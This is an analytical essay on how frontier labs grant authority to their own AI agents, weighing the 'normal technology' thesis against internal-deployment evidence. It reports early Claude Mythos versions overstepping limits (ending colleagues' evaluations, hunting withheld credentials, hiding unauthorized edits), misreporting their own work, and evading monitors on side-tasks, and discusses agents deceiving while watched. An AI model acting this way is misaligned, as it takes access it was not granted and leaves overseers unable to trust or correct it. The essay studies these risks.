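# Do frontier AI labs extend authority to their own AI agents as slowly as other organizations adopt technology?

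## What it means to give an AI agent authority inside a lab

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. They now use their own models to edit code, run experiments and start programs on the labs' machines, as well as to answer questions. People disagree about how labs decide how much of this to allow. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and that organizations give a technology consequential powers only after it has worked reliably in lower-stakes uses. Critics reply that AI labs are an exception because their staff know the tools best, they face pressure from rivals, and the tools can automate the labs' own research.

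### Agents and internal use

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer) or a code repository (a company's shared store of code). A surrounding program sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The program runs the command and sends back the result, and the model picks the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. The surrounding program is one place where a lab can set limits, because it can run a command automatically, ask a person for approval first, or refuse to run it.

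*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, gives a rough chronology. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied snippets of code from chatbots into their editors. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents began to write and edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The question of authority hardly came up with the chatbots, because their code had no effect until a person pasted it somewhere.

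Internal use means use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Policy researchers mostly call it internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work, though not for customers.

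The version of a model that staff use can differ a good deal from the one on sale. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with content filters and usage limits. Staff may get a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Kwon and Casper also list powers that a lab can give an internal system but would not give a customer's chatbot, namely reading private code, writing experimental code, launching training runs and calling other AI systems. Their list covers what labs can do, not necessarily what each one does. Staff can also start using a model before its release. Anthropic's chart of code output marks separate dates for staff access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release.

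### Four dimensions of authority

Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Authority is what the agent may do without asking. Authority has at least four dimensions, and a lab can be generous on one and strict on another.

An agent's reach is the set of systems it can access and the credentials (passwords, keys, logins) it holds. An agent with a copy of one folder can damage that folder, while one running under an engineer's login can access whatever the engineer can.

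An agent's authority includes the actions it may take: reading, writing, spending money or computing time, and publishing. Even read access can be risky, because an agent that can read a secret key and also send messages outside the lab can leak the key.

Duration is how long the agent works without a person watching. Ten minutes of work leaves a handful of steps to review, while a weekend can leave thousands.

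How easily an agent's action can be undone depends partly on the action and partly on the lab's precautions, such as backups. The same permission to delete files is much more dangerous if the lab hasn't backed them up. A published file, however, can't be reliably taken back.

Suppose an engineer notices a training job running at half its usual speed. Training a large model means running one program across thousands of chips for days or weeks, so the slowdown is expensive. She asks an agent to find the cause and fix it.

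In the narrowest version, she gives the agent a copy of the training code and yesterday's logs, but no login to the cluster, the linked machines that run the job. The agent concludes from these files that the chips are waiting for data and proposes a ten-line change. She checks the change and discards it if it is wrong. Otherwise, she applies it and restarts the job herself.

She might next let the agent test its ideas on eight chips that she has set aside. It can then time a change before proposing it, which makes its proposals much better. The agent can now use computing time on a small part of the cluster and works alone for perhaps an hour, so a mistake wastes an hour on eight chips.

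Then she lets it stop the live job, apply its change and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. At first it has to message her before each restart, but after a while she drops that rule and goes home. The agent's changes are now harder to undo. If the job crashes, she can go back to the checkpoint, provided that the agent has not overwritten it. But the agent might have made the job faster by skipping some of the data, and that could go unnoticed until the model has trained for weeks more.

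In the broadest version, the agent has a standing login to the whole cluster. It may pause other teams' jobs to free up chips, start other agents to work on parts of the problem, and merge its change into the shared code, so that every later job runs with it. The engineer's instruction is the same as in the first version, and she checks in on Monday.

Anthropic describes two tasks that resemble the ends of this range. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world training speedups. The task requires very little authority because the goal and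 checks are fixed in advance. The other task was a live incident in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. The account leaves out which commands needed a person's approval and whether the agent kept its access afterwards.

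### Three claims and what would test them

Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of how organizations adopt technology contains three claims that are easy to run together.

One is that authority widens gradually. They describe a path on which a system must behave well in "increasingly consequential situations". Inside a lab, the evidence for this would be a dated record of grants, each a little wider than the last, with enough time in between for mistakes to surface. A sudden jump would count against it, such as giving a model unrestricted access to the cluster in the week its training ends. The case is harder to judge when a new model takes over its predecessor's logins on the first day, which can happen often because labs replace their models often. The new model has skipped the narrow stage, though a chart of permissions would show no change. Whether that is gradual depends on whether the lab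 is trusting a particular model or a product line.

Another claim is that agents earn authority by being reliable. The essay refers to "reliable performance in less critical contexts", which has to come before the authority is granted. A lab would support the claim if it wrote down what an agent had to get right, on work where errors did little harm, and widened the agent's permissions only afterwards. A lab that refused to widen them would support it more strongly, since a test that every model passes may not affect the decision. Granting permissions before the agent had that record would count against the claim, as would granting them because of a deadline, a rival's release or people getting tired of clicking "approve". Capability scores are poor evidence either way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring the length of task that a model completes half of the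 time, and Anthropic cites 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that fails at half of such tasks can be very useful, but it isn't reliable at them.

The remaining claim is that the organization can take the authority back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misbehaviour to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. They do not require a person to approve every action, which they consider an extreme form of oversight that tends to end in rubber-stamping. They also count auditing and monitoring as control. In their sense, then, a lab can stop requiring approvals without losing control, but it must be able to cut off access when it wants to. The best evidence of this is a case in which a lab did cut off an agent's access, including who decided, how long it took, how much work stopped, and whether access was restored before anyone had fixed the cause. A written right to revoke access is weaker evidence,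 because the lab may find that its staff can no longer do the work by hand or that the agent has another route to the same system.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An engineer who removes one confirmation step a week extends authority gradually, but the agent hasn't earned it if she never looks at its record. A lab could test a model exhaustively and then give it full authority at once. And authority that a model has earned slowly and fairly might still be very hard to withdraw, perhaps harder, because so much depends on it by then.

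### Work done and authority held

The familiar figures about AI inside labs measure how much work the models do, not how much authority they have. Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing. If Claude wrote every line and an engineer read and approved every change, that figure would be 100 percent, but Claude would have no authority over the codebase. An agent that writes one line a month and may put it straight into production at night has a good deal of authority, though it barely affects the share of code written by AI.

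Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came closer to the question in September 2026. It covers the amount of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of computing power as separate measurements. It rates the first on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude was at AL4 for 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and at AL5 for none.

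On this scale, "supervises" describes both an engineer who watches her agent run tests on eight chips and one who leaves an agent running over the weekend and comes back on Monday. The scale doesn't record the agent's credentials or whether anyone could reverse the result.

The oversight figures have a similar gap. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents behaved well, that their permissions left them little to do wrong, or that the monitor lets too much through. We would need to know what the agents had permission to do to tell which.

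### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from the labs. Kwon and Casper note that a product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, while outsiders learn about an internal system only what the company chooses to disclose. The law adds little public information. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries on internal use, but these are confidential, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

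A lab can also use its own models to produce the figures it reports about itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the 26 percent figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. It is not obvious which way a lab's own figures would lean, since a lab has reasons to look productive to investors and careful to regulators.

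Outside reviews can help show how reliable a lab's self-reports are. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey offered little evidence about overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that a catastrophe from the model automating research was very unlikely, because other evidence had come in since.

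Anthropic later gave METR much more information, including internal data and interviews with staff, for a study of how fast Anthropic's development was moving. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot of the study because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others move faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for anyone else to check.

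## The argument that reliability must be shown before authority is granted

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued that AI has to earn its authority in their April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, in a discussion of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They were responding to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. Their own example involves a robot rather than an AI lab. Someone asks the robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone thought of giving it more authority.

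### Premises and conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the essay as a statement of a worldview, and the steps of this argument are scattered through it. They are roughly as follows.

- An organization lets an AI system make consequential decisions only after the system has performed reliably where mistakes cost less.
- Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using in business.
- Organizations will always feel tempted to let AI do large tasks from end to end, but this makes the work harder to follow and correct, and the danger discourages them from ceding too much.
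- Regulation slows the use of AI where the stakes are high, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.
- So a system that misreads its instructions will fail while it can still do little harm, and people will stay in control.

The conclusion depends on the premise that organizations insist on a track record before they grant authority. Cost, oversight and regulation explain why they should keep doing so. If those pressures are weak in some kind of organization, little besides habit supports the premise there.

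The argument also depends on good behaviour in low-stakes tasks predicting good behaviour in high-stakes ones. Narayanan and Kapoor claim this for one kind of fault. They say a system that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense would fail the earlier tests. They separately discuss systems that hide their faults.

The point about cost is in some tension with another passage in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that requiring a person to approve every action can turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to "a less safe solution". On their account, then, companies lose business by controlling AI badly and can also lose it by requiring approval for every action. They propose a range of less burdensome controls. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it automatically when it passes a set limit. "Least privilege", a rule from computer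 security, gives each user only the access that the task needs. The argument works for a lab if the lab has controls like these and they take so little time and money that it keeps using them when it is busy.

### Sepsis alerts, self-driving cars and electric factories

The historical evidence comes mostly from the essay's discussion of why AI spreads slowly. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a company that sells hospital record software. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting the diagnosis from the doctor's response to it, which hasn't happened yet when a warning would help.

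Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to show why caution is sensible, but it is an odd example of a technology earning its authority. Hospitals were already using the tool when its faults came out, so earlier tests had missed them. The tool's narrow role presumably limited the damage, since it sent alerts and doctors decided what to do.

A lab has one advantage over those hospitals because it both builds and uses the model, so it can test an agent on the code and machines where the agent will work. But it could easily repeat Epic's mistake. For example, the engineer with the slow training job might test her agent on yesterday's logs. If a colleague had already written the cause of the slowdown in those logs, the agent would do very well on that test but might be useless on a fault that nobody had yet diagnosed.

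Self-driving cars are a better example of authority growing with a track record. Improvements in the technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Regulators could also revoke a company's licence, as they did with Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies.

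Work inside a lab falls somewhere between playing a game and driving a car. When an agent speeds up training code under fixed correctness checks, as in Anthropic's standard test, each attempt is cheap and a computer can score it, so a lab can run thousands. Restarting a live training job is closer to driving, because there is only one job and a bad restart wastes expensive computing time. A lab could therefore build a long record on code-speeding tasks within days and learn very little about live restarts. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a similar divide, a wide and growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones.

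The factory example goes back to the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity did not show up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers. This is good evidence that technology spreads slowly, but the delay had little to do with trust. The owners held back because the gains were small, and a more reliable motor wouldn't have changed that.

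Labs also have much less to rebuild. Even in 2021–2023, before chatbots became part of the work, Anthropic staff wrote code and documents on laptops, so their work was already stored where an agent could read it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organization knows is never written down, so each organization may have to learn for itself how to use AI. That applies to labs too, though a lab that trains its own models can in principle build what it learns into its next model.

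So self-driving cars are the only case where an industry gave a machine more authority as it became more reliable, and that happened on public roads under regulators' oversight.

### Labs as the exception

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look only at the most cautious adopters, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". The reply treats the sepsis tool as a relic of the 2010s. To use a program like that, it argues, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect it to its systems, and train its doctors, while language models needed none of this. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions,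 and says they did so mostly without their institutions' involvement.

The reply also gives an example from a lab. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent sexual descriptions of X's chief executive for hours. The AI Futures Project writers say that nobody had tested the update. xAI briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. If their account is right, a lab gave a system a huge audience without first requiring evidence that it was reliable. But this is a single case involving a public product, and xAI might well be stricter about an agent with access to its own computers.

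The AI Futures Project writers briefly argue that nothing in particular stops labs from quickly adopting their own latest models, because labs are "not heavily regulated" and are naturally very skilled at using AI. As evidence that labs do this, they cite a *TIME* article on how Anthropic uses its own technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of regulation are the rules for medical devices, self-driving cars and aviation, and the trading limits that followed the Flash Crash of 2010. None of these applies to a coding agent on a lab's own cluster. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but that part of the law requires only confidential summaries. Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI and mostly leave its development alone, but a lab that uses AI to develop AI does both. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*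 (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argue against extraordinary government measures and for making society more resilient. That approach would put no new limit on what a lab lets its agents do.

Skill makes an agent easier to test as well as quicker to adopt. People who use an agent all day learn how it tends to fail faster than a hospital's purchasing department could, and they can read its logs and write a monitor for it the same day. A lab that tested quickly would still be establishing trust in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Fast adoption is also weak evidence of how much authority a lab gives its agents. A lab might let every engineer use a new model on its first day and still deny it access to the live training job.

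The claim about aggressive adopters is harder to dismiss. Between labs, it depends on whether rivals copy the lab that delegates most. But something similar could happen inside a single lab. An engineer who can lend an agent her login may in effect set the policy for everyone who depends on the same machines. That would resemble doctors bringing ChatGPT into clinics before their hospitals had set a policy on it.

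*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the premise that poorly controlled AI is unprofitable. It argues that labs racing each other may accept errors in exchange for speed, and that the most safety-minded people may feel the most pressure to hurry because they think a careful lab should win the race. It also argues that a model can be dangerous without making many errors, because one bad error may be enough. It cites the US military's wide use of AI and the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of Anthropic's frontier model as proof that AI already has consequential access. These examples don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as they framed it, since they exclude military AI. The point about a single bad error does count against their argument, because a business can profit from a system that fails very rarely but very badly, at least until the failure happens.

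### Narayanan and Kapoor's answers

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They declined to answer the reply point by point because, they wrote, the two sides' assumptions differ so much that the reply mostly doesn't address their arguments, and their rebuttal would probably have the same problem.

Defenders of this argument have addressed doctors' use of AI, and on the question of authority their case is stronger than their critics'. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has missed something still makes the decision herself, and she can do this every day for years without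 giving the chatbot any authority.

The guide has no comparable answer on labs. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as a causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives everyone many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on AI are external to the technology, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. This is persuasive for a hospital or a law firm, but inside a lab, development and deployment can be the same event. When an agent rewrites the training code for the next model, the lab is using one AI system to build another, and slow customers, professional rules and outside regulators have no part in it. The remaining limits are the supply of chips, staff time for checking, and the lab's own rules.

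They don't expect recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, to lead to superintelligence, because outside bottlenecks would remain. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved."

Their writing in 2026 moves a little closer to the labs. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He acknowledged that AI researchers and software engineers were having to adapt before everyone else. He also said that he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement, and that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everybody out of work. His reason, given in Persuasion's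 *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, is that a more capable AI will take decades to affect the world because there are so many bottlenecks in between.

Kapoor and colleagues say that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress toward it. They report that in their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. This evidence about what agents can do is a reason to doubt that labs will soon hand over whole research programmes. It doesn't show what labs let agents do in the meantime, since a model that writes poor papers may still be very good at restarting jobs.

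The 2025 and 2026 essays in AI as Normal Technology's *The newsletter at a glance* cover lawyers, software engineers and the reliability of agents, but none of their titles is about the permissions labs give their own agents. The objection that labs are an exception is still largely unanswered, and answering it would require evidence about labs.

### What both camps signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, grew out of a two-day workshop that July. People from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

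The two camps agree about the period before "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, both expect industries to hand tasks over slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough and build the necessary tools and ways of working. The *AI 2027* camp therefore accepts something very close to the premise about track records, but only until strong AGI arrives. Its members' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, and a footnote adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier.

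The signatories wrote that, until strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. That description fits Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, since it can complete 12-hour tasks, though it fails at half of them.

Both camps also say that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and their examples include data centers and tech companies. This applies directly to labs, although the Asterisk essay does not say where control begins. Once the engineer's agent has its login to the whole cluster, it is at least partway to running a data center, though she can still cut it off on Monday.

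The wording here is "should", whereas the April essay described what organizations do. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not mind, since their guide calls the normal-technology view as much a prescription as a prediction. But the difference matters to the argument about labs, because if organizations reliably withheld control from unproven systems, there would be little need to tell them to. The signatories also note that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research as fast as possible, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous whichever camp is right.

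*AI 2027* says in another footnote that handing important decisions to AI might make sense one day, after somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled, but that nobody is close to showing this. This standard of proof is, if anything, stricter than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose robot only had to behave sensibly on smaller errands.

### How much a clean record can prove

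How much evidence would an agent need to earn a given amount of authority? Suppose that each run of an agent has the same chance *p* of going badly wrong, and that the runs are independent, so that one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we can look for the value of *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

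(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95 percent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 7 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
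| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 70,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

A record of 70,000 clean runs would show that an agent is reliable enough for most jobs, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 23,000. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each finished one task, that rate would produce more than one failure on average. A single failure in the 70,000 runs would also raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 15,000.

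How low the failure rate must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that letting the agent restart the live training job without asking saves the engineer $50 of her time, and that a bad restart wastes $5 million of computing. The saving is worth the risk only if fewer than 1 restart in 100,000 goes wrong. She would need 300,000 clean restarts to show that, and no training job restarts that often. Now suppose that the lab keeps protected backups and checks the job every hour, so that a bad restart costs at most $5,000. The break-even rate becomes 1 in 100, and 300 clean restarts are enough. Limiting the loss from a bad restart has cut the evidence she needs by a factor of a thousand. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who include reversible actions among the controls they recommend. It also means that a lab can reasonably give an agent more authority without further evidence that the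 agent is reliable.

The calculation so far favors the agent because it assumes that every run came from the same model doing the same kind of work, and that someone noticed every failure.

When a lab replaces the model, the count of clean runs strictly starts again at zero. If 60,000 of the clean runs belong to last month's model and 10,000 to the new one, the new model's runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. An engineer may reasonably expect the new model to be at least as careful as the old one, but that is a judgment about how the lab trains its models, which the 60,000 runs don't test.

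Past reliability is weaker evidence in a new setting, because low authority makes some kinds of failure impossible. While the agent had only eight chips to work with, it could not pause another team's job, so the fact that it never did so is no evidence that it would refrain when it could. As the sepsis tool showed, good results can fail to carry over even when the task has the same name. A lab can get some useful evidence by having the agent propose riskier actions and recording the proposals instead of carrying them out, as long as somebody reads them carefully.

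The runs may not be independent, either. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and much of the work in a lab is repetitive. If the 70,000 runs were 700 kinds of task done 100 times each, and the agent always handled a given kind in the same way, they would count as only 700 runs, and the bound would be about 1 in 230. The Asterisk signatories make the related point that an AI system can do a task well on average and still, at its worst, behave far worse than any person would.

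Some failures will also go unnoticed. If the lab's checks catch a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). With checks that catch one failure in ten, 70,000 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,300. When the agent speeds up a training job by skipping some of the data, for example, its run looks like a success for weeks.

Deception is a more serious problem than any of these. An agent might behave well while it has little power or thinks someone is watching, and badly once it has the cluster login. In that case the 70,000 runs measure how it behaves without the login and put no limit on what it does with it, and more runs of the same kind would not help. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies. A spotless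 record would not rule this out, because a spy would take care to have one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they call it a "mere engineering problem", if an important one. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, which a spy-catcher cannot do with a suspect, though how much this helps depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in methods for examining it. They also argue that better AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself, and that other defences can limit the harm from a deceptive system.

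That may turn out to be right, but it is a different argument from the one about the robot and the paperclips, where the system's own mistakes revealed the problem in time. A deceptive system would not make such mistakes, so people would have to find the problem another way or limit what the system can access. By November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had signed the Asterisk essay, which says that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. It recommends treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe. A lab could follow that advice before an agent had any track record.

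## What a model must pass before lab staff may use it

A lab first has to decide how much authority to give a new model when training produces a version good enough to use. It could extend that authority in steps: run tests, let a small group try the model, open it to most staff, and only then let it work as an agent on internal platforms. In the best-documented case, in February 2026, Anthropic moved Claude Mythos Preview from a small group of testers to wide use as an agent in a single step, after one day of checks.

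### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, a public report on the model's tests and behaviour, describes the first review Anthropic had arranged before wide internal use of a model. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot, a saved version of the unfinished model, was ready. Those snapshots could go straight into coding tools that offer "auto mode", in which a program checks the agent's actions so nobody has to approve each one.

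Mythos improved so much in training that Anthropic worried about what it might do to the company's own systems. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of agentic tools and let only a small group test it. Meanwhile, staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents and monitored what the model did with them. They also ran a large automated audit of its behaviour and tested a version they had altered to make it less likely to recognize a test. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal the company's root encryption keys or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it refused, even under pressure.

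The team combined the results into one recommendation, research leadership reviewed it, and Anthropic gave staff access to the model on February 24. The people who decided this presumably had a lot to gain from using the model.

Early versions then caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. When a researcher asked one to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, it ended everyone's similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Other versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and in several cases obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them. One found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the change history.

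The review missed the worst of this behaviour, and Anthropic gives three reasons. Its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long sessions, a small group of testers can't produce the variety of work a whole company does, and a one-day deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures. Anthropic writes that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. In hindsight it considers that risk manageable, and it considers the final version much better. It plans to repeat the review with future models, after rehearsing it on earlier snapshots and adding more tests inside real coding tools.

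On April 7, six weeks after its staff got Mythos, Anthropic offered the model to a limited number of outside partners, for cybersecurity work only. It urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. Anthropic restricted the partners mostly because of the model's hacking skills, so comparing their access with staff access is a little unfair. But for part of those six weeks, staff had been working with versions more reckless than the one the partners received.

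The public learned about the risks of internal use late, too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, provides for regular Risk Reports. These cover a model used only by staff if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The most capable model in the February 2026 report was Claude Opus 4.6, although staff started using Mythos that month. The version of the policy that took effect in February also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

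### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If an agent is a substantial advance on earlier ones, the framework applies even when only OpenAI's staff will use it. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or somebody he designates decides.

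By August 2026 OpenAI had decided that it needed broader checks. After early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". It was also delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, until smaller runs had produced more of that evidence. In effect, these requirements apply well before any member of staff has the finished model.

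Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system's risks are acceptable. It first applied them to public releases, then in September 2025 extended them to large-scale internal use of models that cross its threshold for speeding up AI research, because wide use inside the company could also be dangerous. A corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate. A model below the threshold needs no such safety case, and the framework leaves Google DeepMind a good deal of room to decide what counts as large-scale.

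### Whether a model earns its access

These frameworks mainly test whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A model can pass because it is too weak to cause one, or because the lab has good safeguards around it. Both are reasonable grounds for letting staff use it, but neither is the track record Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The agent that finds the fault in a slow training job might be useless at building a weapon and still be careless with other people's jobs.

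The one-day review of Mythos did look at behaviour. It found that the early snapshot was better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing. The snapshot also tended to misrepresent its own work, inventing steps it hadn't carried out and, on hard mathematics, submitting proofs it knew were wrong. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. That was defensible if the question was whether the model would try to sabotage Anthropic. But if a model must earn authority through reliability, false reports of its own work would be a strong reason to keep its permissions narrow for a while.

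A day was also far too short to build a track record. Anthropic found that early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. By the 3/*n* bound from the previous section, reviewers would need about 300,000 clean interactions to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment, which took far longer than the review, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. Targeted tests can provoke rare behaviour more often than ordinary work does, so the reviewers had a better chance of finding it than this calculation implies, but a small group working for a day still mostly finds common failures.

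Anthropic points out that if it limits a model to a few people, it sees too little of what the model does, but if it gives the model to everyone, it finds the rare failures on live systems. A lab could avoid this dilemma by widening access over several weeks and starting the new model with fewer credentials than its predecessor had. OpenAI came closer to this with a model it had trained to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with limited, monitored internal use and paused access when the model misbehaved in ways that its tests had missed.

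Mythos therefore got wide access by passing a short test, and built up its record afterwards. OpenAI's model had something more like a probationary period, which it failed. On this evidence, a model earns its access to a lab's systems only when the lab chooses to start small. Anthropic's earlier practice shows that until 2026 a lab could skip even the test.

### Permission in medicine and aviation

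Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on regulators to slow the use of AI where the stakes are high. Medicine and aviation are good comparisons because their regulators control experiments as well as the sale of finished products, and a lab's internal use of AI is more like an experiment than a sale.

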